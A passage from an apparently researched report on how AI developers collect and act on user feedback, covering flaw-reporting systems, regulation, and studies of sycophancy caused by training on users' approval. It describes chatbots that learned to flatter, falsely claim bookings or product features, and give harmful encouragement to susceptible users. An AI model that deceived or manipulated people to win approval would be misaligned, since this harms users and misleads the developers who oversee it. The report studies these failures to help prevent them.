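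Arena can correct some biases much more easily than someone who collects complaints. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a set of votes in which visitors favoured the answer on the left. Since the site knows which model was on the left, it could estimate this preference and correct for it by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry model. It also corrected for an advantage held by models from the same company as the one the visitor had already been talking to. Nobody has equally good records of the people who had a bad experience and didn't report it.

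The company is also relying less on votes alone. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out longer tasks. The rankings are based partly on what users do, such as downloading a file or asking the agent to try again. One score originally rewarded agents for fixing a mistake after a user corrected them, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. In September Arena changed the score to reward agents for getting things right the first time. In October it added an index of failures such as acting without permission and claiming to have finished an unfinished task. This index could catch the assistant that falsely reported booking a flight, even if its user had given it five stars.

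## Whether developers act on what users report

Good evidence of a fault protects nobody until someone changes the system. Suppose the woman who takes warfarin reports the chatbot's advice about ibuprofen. The support worker who receives her report may not know that the two drugs are dangerous together. A pharmacist would know, but could not work out why the model gave that answer. An engineer could investigate, but may need a product manager's permission. The support worker then has to reply to the woman, perhaps without hearing what the engineer did.

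Her report can also go to a company that cannot fix the fault. If she used the chatbot through a pharmacy's app, the pharmacy would get the complaint, but only the developer could retrain the model. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. To fix a fault, developers need to know the model's version, how the user accessed the model and where the user was, since laws differ by location. Most of the reporting systems asked only for the model's name, or left the other details to an open text box.

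Ratings can change a model without any of these people reading them, because developers can train on them directly, whereas a written report has an effect only if someone acts on it. Training on ratings contributed to the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

### Inside the company

For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people from nine technology companies who had all tried involving users in testing AI products. Eleven also helped design an ideal report form and two ways of organising an audit. Nine of the 12 looked for problems with users' help as part of their job, and the other three did so on their own initiative. All worked in the United States, mostly for large firms. They already believed in involving users, so they were presumably keener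 on it than their colleagues.

All 12 practitioners found it hard to combine and interpret what users told them. In ordinary crowdsourcing, a company discards the answers of someone who keeps disagreeing with everyone else, but in an audit that person may be the only one who can see the fault. One practitioner gave the example of a text sample that everyone finds harmless except "auditor number 39".

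Their managers, however, wanted numbers. If one auditor in 40 objects to an answer, the objection rate is 2.5%, which makes the fault look negligible even if it affects everyone who shares that auditor's background. When developers asked one researcher what percentage of users disliked a recommendation, the researcher could offer only a complicated story, which the product manager called "distracting and counterproductive". The same researcher needed large-scale evidence to get approval for studies with new communities, but none existed because the company had never thought of those communities as users.

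Eight of the 12 said companies put some users' problems ahead of others'. One explained that if a group of researchers from a major institute and a single user from a community college both raised concerns, the business team would have to address the researchers' concerns first. Another said business teams sometimes ignored findings from people outside the product's target audience.

Fear of bad press may make companies reluctant to invite user reports, but public pressure also makes some of them act, as Twitter did over its cropping software. Six of the practitioners doubted that their companies would fully support user audits, and several feared bad press. One had seen users look for the worst output they could get and post it on social media instead of reporting it. Another practitioner's company had started involving users only after public pressure.

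Companies need information about the people who send reports to tell whose experience the reports represent. All 12 practitioners had trouble getting this information because of privacy rules. Some also hesitated to tell users much about how a model worked, in case competitors found out.

What users said sometimes changed what a company did. Five practitioners collected quotations from users to persuade their colleagues, and one said that bad experiences persuaded business owners more than graphs did. A team building software to predict who would donate to an institution talked to past donors from minority backgrounds, realised that its data favoured rich white people, and changed its approach to the whole problem. This is a much larger change than correcting one output, although Deng and colleagues did not test whether the new model was better. Their interviews with 12 people show what kinds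 of obstacle exist, but not how common each one is.

Later work has made more progress on how to interpret reports than on who decides what to do about them. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a report form based partly on studies with practitioners. Users write what they observed, then why it could be harmful and to whom, and tag the type of harm and the group affected. A product team can use the tags to sort reports without losing the users' explanations, but it still has to persuade someone to fix the problem.

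A few participants in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a study of AI companions, said they had tried to report harmful experiences and met with "deflection, blame, or silence". One had encountered harmful behaviour on several platforms and felt dismissed by support channels, community forums and developers. These accounts come from only a few people and don't include the companies' side.

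### What a better form can do

Companies have little guidance on how to design feedback tools for generative AI. To provide some, eBay worked with outside researchers on *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features, such as ChatGPT, Google Search and Amazon's shopping assistant. Eight had no way to give feedback about those features, and the researchers documented how the other 32 collected it. Then 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each rated three feedback tools against 11 criteria, such as how easy the tool was to find and how clear its wording was.

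Many feedback tools were hard to find. Some icons appeared only when a user hovered over an answer or held it down, and some products accepted feedback on their website but not in their mobile app. The wording was often unclear too, with options such as "being lazy" and "text rendering", and even the eBay staff struggled to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". Options for reporting harm, bias or offensive content were sometimes missing, or available only through a separate menu.

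The tools also gave people little reason to use them. A typical message was that feedback would help improve the model, which mainly benefits the company. Most products did not explain what would happen to the feedback, who would see it or which parts of the conversation the company would receive. Some sent the user's vote to the company before showing the privacy notice.

The researchers then built a clickable mock-up of a better tool. Users could click a thumb icon and stop there, or go on to choose from eight common complaints or write a comment. They then saw a thank-you message and had six seconds to withdraw their feedback. Thirteen American eBay users aged 36 to 70 tried the mock-up, each imagining a particular problem, such as a biased or inaccurate answer.

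Their reactions exposed some faults that the designers had missed:

- Some people with a serious problem passed over the thumbs, because they thought these only recorded a vote. They looked for a "report" option or customer support instead.
- Most were unsure whether they could choose several complaints at once, or wrongly assumed they couldn't.
- Participants took "unsafe" to mean physical danger, and overlooked online threats such as harassment.
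- Some thought the text box was only for problems that weren't on the list, when it was also meant for details.

The researchers changed the design in response, for example by merging three confusing options into "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful". They also recommended a separate route for serious problems. Most participants liked having both a list and a text box. Several thought the list would help the company send a complaint to the right team and the text would explain the problem.

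The study shows less about whether product teams would find the new tool useful. The eBay employees rated existing tools and advised on the design, but nobody tested whether they could do more with reports from the mock-up than with those they already received. eBay plans to base a new feedback template on the mock-up, which suggests the company sees some value in it. eBay funded two of the researchers, employed the other two and edited the paper to protect confidential information. To limit bias, the researchers from outside eBay ran and analysed the user tests.

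A good feedback form also does not show that developers fix the problems users report. Some participants had doubted that product teams would read their feedback. After trying the mock-up, participants said that its focus on AI made them more confident that eBay would try to resolve problems. But the problems were imaginary and the mock-up sent nothing to anyone, so their confidence came entirely from the design. Frik and colleagues recommend telling users that the company will take their feedback seriously, even if it probably won't contact them, but a company could show that message without reading the feedback.

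### Disclosure with a right of appeal

Computer security has a more demanding process for handling reports, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a security hole tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the problem before telling the public. When Google researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data, for example, they told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. Waiting protects users while the company works on a fix, and the deadline gives the company a reason to finish it.

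Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, propose extending this practice to other faults in AI, such as bias. Since every model makes some mistakes, they judge a report against the company's own description of its system. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The company publishes a document, called a model card or system card, that states what the system is for, how well it should perform and which known faults the company does not expect to fix soon.
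2. A user submits one or more examples and argues that they contradict the card.
3. The company checks whether the examples support the complaint, then decides whether the fault falls within what the card promises.
4. If the company rejects the report, the user can appeal to an independent panel. The panel can examine confidential data that the company would not show to the user.
5. If the company or the panel accepts the report, the examples join the company's tests, which it repeats on later versions in case the fault comes back.

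Suppose a company promises in a card that its chatbot will give dangerously wrong answers to no more than one in 1,000 questions about drug interactions, and a user submits three such answers. If the user asked only three questions, chosen at random, the promise is almost certainly false, because if it were true, all three answers would be dangerously wrong only about once in a billion times. If the user asked 3,000 questions and submitted the three failures, the chatbot's failure rate was exactly the promised maximum. The company could reject the second report on statistical grounds, and the panel could check that decision by asking for the company's own test results.

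With a complaint button, the company alone decides what counts as a fault, does not have to explain its decision, and can let a fault return in the next version without anyone outside the company noticing.

One weakness of the procedure is that the company writes the card. The company could say that the chatbot is not for medical questions and reject the woman's report about warfarin as out of scope. Cattell and colleagues therefore suggest a "common use" clause. Once enough people use a system for some purpose, faults in that use become reportable, whatever the company intended. But the panel would have power only over companies that agreed to accept its rulings. A user who thinks the system should not exist would also have no grounds for appeal, because the panel compares the system with its stated purpose. The procedure is therefore better suited to the argument from knowledge than to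 the argument from rights.

With general-purpose models, several companies' systems may also share a fault. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so the person who found the fault has to write to each company separately. The reporting forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers did not know where to send a report, so ordinary users are unlikely to know either.

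FLARE-AI, the system that the researchers built in response, lets a person write one report, with only six compulsory fields, and send it to many organisations. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described the system at its release in July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or quicker decisions about them, and Longpre and colleagues leave this to future research. It also cannot make a company act on the reports it receives.

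### A duty to collect and a duty to act

Laws and standards can require a company to collect feedback, to act on it, or both. A company that stores every complaint but reads none meets only the requirement to collect feedback.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out the practices in the agency's AI risk framework. It recommends that organisations "collect, consider, prioritize, and integrate" feedback from outsiders about a system's effects. They should let users and affected communities report problems and appeal against the system's decisions, and use these reports when measuring how well it works. Developers should regularly build "adjudicated" feedback into the design, which presumably means feedback that someone has examined and found valid. Organisations should also tell affected communities about errors. These practices come close to a full feedback loop, but the framework is voluntary.

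The US state of Oregon has turned these recommendations into a short policy for AI systems that its agencies build or configure. State of Oregon's *User Feedback* (2026) recommends thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, a list of complaint types and an optional email address for follow-up questions. Someone responsible for the system should review the feedback regularly and rank problems by severity. Before an agency continues to use a system, that person should be able to say that a human will see each complaint and that "repeated issues will change the system". For higher-risk uses, people must also be able to take a problem to a human and get a response. In June, the state was still working out further requirements for such uses.

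The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main duties here apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. That probably includes the benefits office's fraud software but not a general chatbot that someone asks about medicines. Under Article 72, companies that supply high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. The data can come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources, so a company could comply without asking the people affected.

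Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a supplier with reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A complaint triggers this duty only if it gives the supplier reason to suspect a breach. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act complain to the national authority that supervises the market. The authority must take such complaints into account in its work, but the person who complains has no right to have the system changed.

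Many of these duties are not yet in effect. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) lists the amended monitoring requirement as in force with a grace period. According to datenrecht.ch (2026), a legal news site, the requirements for the high-risk uses named in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that other high-risk deadlines have moved to 2028.

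California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, gives the public a very narrow reporting channel. The state's Office of Emergency Services must provide a way for developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident", such as a developer losing control of a model in a way that injures someone, or a catastrophe that kills more than 50 people. If a woman bled after following a chatbot's advice, that would not qualify. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

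### How many reports lead to a change

None of these studies shows what share of users' reports leads to a change. Deng and colleagues asked about obstacles, and Frik and colleagues studied the form rather than what happened to the feedback. The closest figures concern publicly known harms. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) catalogued how people and organisations responded to harm caused by AI, and found 97 cases in which AI companies removed content or recalled a product and 53 in which they paid compensation. These counts show that companies sometimes act, but not how often, because they leave out cases in which a company should have acted and didn't. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) comes closer by comparing incidents in the AI Incident Database that received a response with those that didn't, but a company can respond to the news stories collected there without fixing anything.

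The missing record would not be hard to design. NIST suggests that organisations report how long they take to respond to a fault and how long they take to repair it. *Collective Recourse for Generative Urban Visualizations* (2025), a proposal for handling complaints about AI-generated pictures of cities, adds explicit criteria for closing a case and a public dashboard. For the warfarin report, a useful record might look like this:

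| What the company records | Hypothetical entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| When the report arrived, and how many were similar | 3 March; 14 others | Shows how long people were at risk |
| Decision and reason | A pharmacist confirmed the error | Lets an outsider check the decision |
| Whether the company already knew | No | Shows whether users contributed anything new |
| Change made | New training examples on 20 March | Separates a repair from an apology |
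| Re-test on new questions about blood thinners | Dangerous answers fell from 12% to 1% | Shows whether the repair extends beyond one question |
| Reply to the user | Sent on 21 March | Shows whether she received a correction |

A single percentage of reports acted on would be much less informative than separate percentages for minor and dangerous faults, because trivial faults are often easier to fix. Suppose two companies each receive reports of 50 minor faults and 10 dangerous ones. The first fixes 45 minor faults and no dangerous ones, which is 75% of the total. The second fixes 20 minor faults and 9 dangerous ones, which is 48%. The second company scores lower, although it has done far more to protect its users.

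A company can also improve its repair rate by rejecting valid reports. If it confirms 50 faults and fixes 45, it can advertise a repair rate of 90%. If it dismissed another 450 real faults, it has fixed only 9% of the real faults users reported. An outside auditor could detect this by checking a random sample of the rejected reports.

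## What happens when models are trained on users' approval

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The company had started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other changes, and the new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI then published an account of its mistakes, but it included no measurements, so outsiders cannot tell how much the clicks contributed. Meta has since published an experiment that varied the weight given to users' approval and measured the results.

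### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains a model on example answers, then has it write its own answers and scores them with several reward signals. These reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for its models, and whether users like it. The result depends on how much weight each signal gets.

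OpenAI's April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed the model's memory of past conversations and used fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

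Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a frank answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores them 5 and 9.

| Weight on thumbs | Frank answer's total | Flattering answer's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The frank answer scores higher than the flattering one until the weight on thumbs ratings passes one third. At a weight of 20%, it leads by 0.8 points. If two other changes each add half a point to the flattering answer, it moves ahead only when both are made, so a developer who tested each change separately would have found nothing wrong.

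The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their clicks, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

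Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and monitored usage and user reports over the next two days. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

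OpenAI used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help train the model and then to help decide that it was ready, and the ratings misled the company both times. The A/B test could not be an independent check, because a model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval.

But users also helped to expose the fault. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this". Approval can rise while serious complaints come in. If 60 more users in every thousand click thumbs-up and 20 write that the chatbot egged them on in an argument, the average rating improves, and only the 20 messages show what is wrong. Noshin and colleagues found that Reddit users who noticed flattery could often explain how they had detected it. OpenAI does not explain how much the withdrawal was due to complaints rather than its own monitoring.

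The company promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some versions early, give more weight to its testers' impressions and announce even small updates. It said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when using feedback, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

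### Meta's experiment with hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot on heart reactions. Users can press and hold an answer to add a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of answers. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict how likely an answer was to get a heart.

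They then trained three versions of a language model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Reward models trained on expert annotators' choices scored helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
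| Hearts per million answers, roughly | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | Baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in the two versions trained on hearts.

The 28% increase amounts to only 280 extra hearts per million answers. The 9.7% increase is barely distinguishable from chance, with a margin of error from about 7 to about 187 extra hearts per million. To gain these hearts, Meta changed how the model answered everyone, including the great majority who never click a heart.

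Training on approval can go wrong even when nobody wants flattery, as the farewells show. People often attach a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model learned this pattern, and training then made farewells more common. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

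A chatbot that keeps saying goodbye is easy to spot by reading a few conversations, but other weaknesses of the reward model are harder to see. It was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request, because people rarely give a heart to a refusal. The researchers tried to filter out such examples, with little effect. Training on hearts also made the chatbot more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users may be especially open to influence.

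The study also produced evidence in favour of using feedback. The researchers used the reward model to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly on hearts, on the same 10,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen when it tried these versions on users. Hearts, which users give to one answer in a thousand, were therefore enough to predict before a release whether users would like a new version more.

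Because the reward model predicts hearts and not accuracy, Han and colleagues advise using it alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The ten versions also were not trained to score well. Once a developer trains a model to raise its score, the model can do so by adding farewells, which makes the score a worse guide to conversation quality.

### From simulated users to real ones

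Williams and colleagues had warned in 2024 that training on users' approval could lead to worse things than flattery. They used small models, now long out of date, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the chatbot talked to these simulated users, received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and was trained on the results. Within a few rounds, a chatbot that had started out well behaved was encouraging violence, theft and drug use if the user wanted encouragement.

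In their most worrying experiment, the researchers gave simulated users backgrounds that made some seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and others able to make their own decisions. Only the gullible or dependent users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A company could easily miss this. If it read 30 randomly chosen conversations, there would be a 55% chance that none involved a susceptible user (0.98³⁰).

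The safeguards the researchers tried were unreliable. Adding ordinary safety training, up to 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so a developer might have concluded that the problem was solved. Filtering out harmful conversations often helped, but the assistant that had learned to lie about failed flight bookings began to avoid bad ratings more subtly, by talking users out of booking. It asked, for example, whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

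These experiments show what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but the researchers designed the simulated users to reward them. Later work suggests that real users like this exist. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. The most common severe problem, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

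The researchers also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. In some of the risky conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word. Some users who sent them later regretted it, and one said "it wasn't me".

These ratings come from the minority of users who leave them, and the researchers mostly measured the risk of harm rather than harm itself. They also did not test whether training on the ratings would make such conversations more common. But the ratings would favor such conversations, and adding a second signal might not prevent an increase. A reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the riskier answer higher in the researchers' tests.

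A chatbot can also adapt to a susceptible user without being trained on approval. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on messages in which the user made a claim that might need correcting. Putting a profile of the user just before the message increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Many chatbots now store facts about their users, so removing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from training would not solve this problem. OpenAI has also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

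### How much people like being agreed with

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026) reports the best-known experiments on how people rate sycophancy. The researchers first tested 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers other Reddit users had judged to have behaved badly, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

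The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read one reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, over eight rounds. Half got a chatbot that endorsed what they had done, and half got one that disapproved.

Across the experiments, participants rated the quality of the endorsing answers about 9 to 15% higher. They also trusted the endorsing chatbot's competence and honesty about 6 to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

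The endorsing chatbot made participants worse at judging their own behaviour. After the live conversations, they were 25% more convinced they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half admitted fault or apologised after endorsement, compared with three quarters after disapproval. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* adds that participants found both kinds of chatbot equally objective, which suggests they did not notice the bias.

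The experiments compared endorsement only with disapproval, so they cannot show whether people like flattery or just dislike criticism. The researchers had tried neutral answers, but readers often took these as approval.

In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) tested five degrees of support instead of two. The table lists their levels, with invented replies to a man who skipped his sister's wedding because of a work deadline.

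| Level | Example reply |
|---|---|
| Critical | You put a deadline ahead of a day she can't repeat. |
| Neutral | You had a deadline, and your sister expected you to be there. |
| Affirmative | That was a hard choice, and I can see why you felt torn. She may still be hurt. |
| Sycophantic | You did the right thing, and she should respect your commitment. |
| Hyper-sycophantic | Your dedication is extraordinary, and she is lucky to have you as a brother. |

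The researchers collected about 1,000 usable questionnaires from people who had read a chatbot's replies to disputes at work or in private life. Participants trusted the chatbot most and rated it most competent when its replies were neutral or affirmative, and both ratings fell once the replies became sycophantic. Affirmative replies usually seemed warmest, but in personal conflicts about relationships, people found the most extreme flattery warmer than ordinary sycophancy. Participants were reading about other people's disputes, and they might have been less critical of praise for themselves.

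Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions and let people use the resulting chatbots. One version put accuracy first, one was mildly sycophantic, one was strongly sycophantic, and one had no special instructions. The researchers also challenged each version's answers to factual questions to see whether it would give in to a user who was wrong. After these challenges, the accuracy-first version had 81.9% of the answers right, the version with no special instructions 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic one 44.7%, and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. Without such pressure, all four did about equally well on a test of general knowledge.

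Two hundred people then discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. They rated the accurate version lowest for respect and satisfaction. Its average satisfaction score was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, which people also trusted more. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one. Another 198 people got help writing emails, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ noticeably between versions.

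Together, these two studies suggest that people approve less of a chatbot that criticizes them and more of one that offers moderate support, and that further flattery adds little approval or even reduces it. But the ordinary version gave up far more correct answers under pressure than the accurate one, and people still preferred it, so their ratings would give a developer no reason to make it firmer. It may still be possible to have both accuracy and approval, because Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the accurate version's disagreement or only the way it was expressed, and they measured accuracy and approval on different tasks.

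The studies also leave unexplained why users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the new version of GPT-4o if extra flattery earns no extra approval. OpenAI's first statement said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and overlooked how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, which may explain the result. Praise that is pleasant in one answer may become irritating after a week. The experiments could not test this because each participant's ratings came from a single session.

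People's ratings can also change without any change in how a chatbot affects them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Those who saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong trusted it slightly less, and were less inclined to return to it, than those who saw no banner. People whose banner also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being rated its answers lower too. But neither warning reliably made people less sure that they were right or more willing to make amends, though the margins of error don't rule out a small benefit. A company that judged the warnings by users' ratings would overestimate how much they helped people resist flattery.

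### How much of the flattery comes from ratings

Recent work suggests that ordinary preference data contributes less to sycophancy than many researchers had assumed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human choices between pairs of answers. For each pair, an automated grader judged which answer was more agreeable and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic gathered from paid workers, people chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points for votes on Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points for Community Alignment, which covers people in five countries.

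Much of this agreement was appropriate, since many of the users' claims were true. The important cases are those in which the user was wrong. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena favoured agreement by 23.4 points, but people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Visitors to Chatbot Arena may vote for the answer they enjoy, while Community Alignment's annotators knew the exercise was more deliberate. The method a developer uses to collect judgements, and the people it collects them from, may therefore matter as much as the decision to collect them.

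*Don't Blame The Preferences* found that models were often sycophantic before the stage of training that uses preferences. Across three models and three tests, sycophancy rose after that stage in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and stayed the same or fell in the other five.

Neither study shows that the signal OpenAI added was harmless, because both examined standard preference datasets rather than clicks from people using a product for their own purposes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also did their research at Meta, which has an interest in the answer.

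### Remedies

The most common remedy is to train on several signals at once, but OpenAI and Meta both did this, so it is not enough by itself. If a developer simply adds the signals together, high approval can make up for poor quality. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer already scores well on helpfulness, though they leave this for future work. In the example above, the main signal gave the frank answer 8 and the flattering answer 6, so a minimum score of 7 would rule out the flattering answer however many people liked it. This method would fail whenever the helpfulness signal also gave flattery a high score.

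Replacing users with an AI judge can cause the same fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using a judge whose marking criteria emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model's rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than when the criteria played those values down. The researchers deliberately chose values likely to favour flattery, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

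Developers can also correct the data or the reward. If the user's claim is true in nine out of ten rated conversations, for example, agreeing will usually be right, and a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking for this imbalance and giving more weight to cases in which the user needed correcting. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a correction to the reward itself. That correction remains theoretical, but the paper cites earlier experiments in which a penalty reduced sycophancy.

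Asking for ratings later addresses a different weakness, which is that people usually rate advice before they know how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with chatbots that advised simulated customers. They measured how well each purchase served the customer as follows:

- A customer who bought nothing scored 0.
- A customer who bought a product that lacked a feature they needed scored −1.
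- A customer who bought a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price they paid. Someone who paid $1,000 for a television when an $800 one would have done scored 0.8.

When the chatbot was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose steadily while their average score fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim falsely, for example, that a television had a very high-resolution screen. The researchers then changed one step, so that before giving a rating, each customer learned what would happen after the purchase, such as that the screen was not what they needed. Satisfaction and scores now rose together. Exaggerating no longer helped the chatbot get better ratings, because its claims could not change what the customer found out. A separate study with real people also found better purchases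 and higher satisfaction.

This is the most promising of the remedies for training, but it suits some uses much better than others. A shopper can find out in minutes whether a television has the right screen. The woman who asked about warfarin might not know for a week whether the advice had harmed her. A man who has quarrelled with his sister may never find out what would have happened if he had apologised. Companies would also have to persuade people to return to give a rating, and those who had a bad experience might have left for good.

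Training a chatbot to bring people back could reward flattery over a longer period, because the *Science* experiments found that flattery made people more inclined to return. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and whether people keep using the product is a tempting measure of it. Meta chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the following week.

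Finally, a developer can keep approval out of training and use it only to find problems. This removes the direct pressure to please, but some of it can return when the developer chooses what to release. If a company tries 20 versions and launches the one with the most thumbs-up, it is still selecting for approval. Han and colleagues suggest that Meta could use its reward model to block any version that would get fewer hearts. Applied strictly, such a rule might have stopped OpenAI from returning to the less flattering GPT-4o if users in a quick test had again preferred the flattering one.

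Approval is more useful when a developer compares it with an independent judgement of the same conversation, as the study of Claude did.

| | Users approve | Users disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| An independent check finds no problem | Probably a good answer | Perhaps an unwelcome truth, or a fault that the check missed |
| An independent check finds a problem | Perhaps flattery or false reassurance | A fault that users can see |

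GPT-4o's flattery belonged in the bottom left of this table, so staff need to read approved conversations as well as complaints. They also need to read a random sample of unrated conversations. At Meta, 999 of every 1,000 answers got no heart, and a missing heart does not show whether the user was unhappy, indifferent or unaware of the button.

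## Whether public participation produces measurably better systems

Besides rating or complaining about an existing product, people can take part earlier by helping to choose a system's goals, write its rules or set the tests it must pass. Magana Arango and Shilton searched Google, Google Scholar and YouTube, in English and Spanish, for projects from 2017 to 2024 that had involved people outside the core research team. They stopped when further projects no longer added a new region, method or theoretical approach. The 95 projects they collected therefore show the variety of participatory AI, but not how common each kind is or how often it succeeds.

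About half the projects (52%) came from North America and Europe. Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania had 25 projects between them, though the choice of search languages may have widened this gap. Organisers relied most on workshops or working groups and on interviews. Only 57 projects described their methods in enough detail for the researchers to tell which development tasks organisers had shared with participants. The table summarises how sharing each task might help.

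| Shared task | Possible gain in participants' trust | Possible gain in trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | They learn why someone wants to automate this task | Developers choose a problem that suits the setting |
| Choosing data and measures | They learn the reasons for the choice | The data and measures fit the setting better |
| Collecting and labelling data | They learn what the data leave out | Developers spot bias and unacceptable uses of data |
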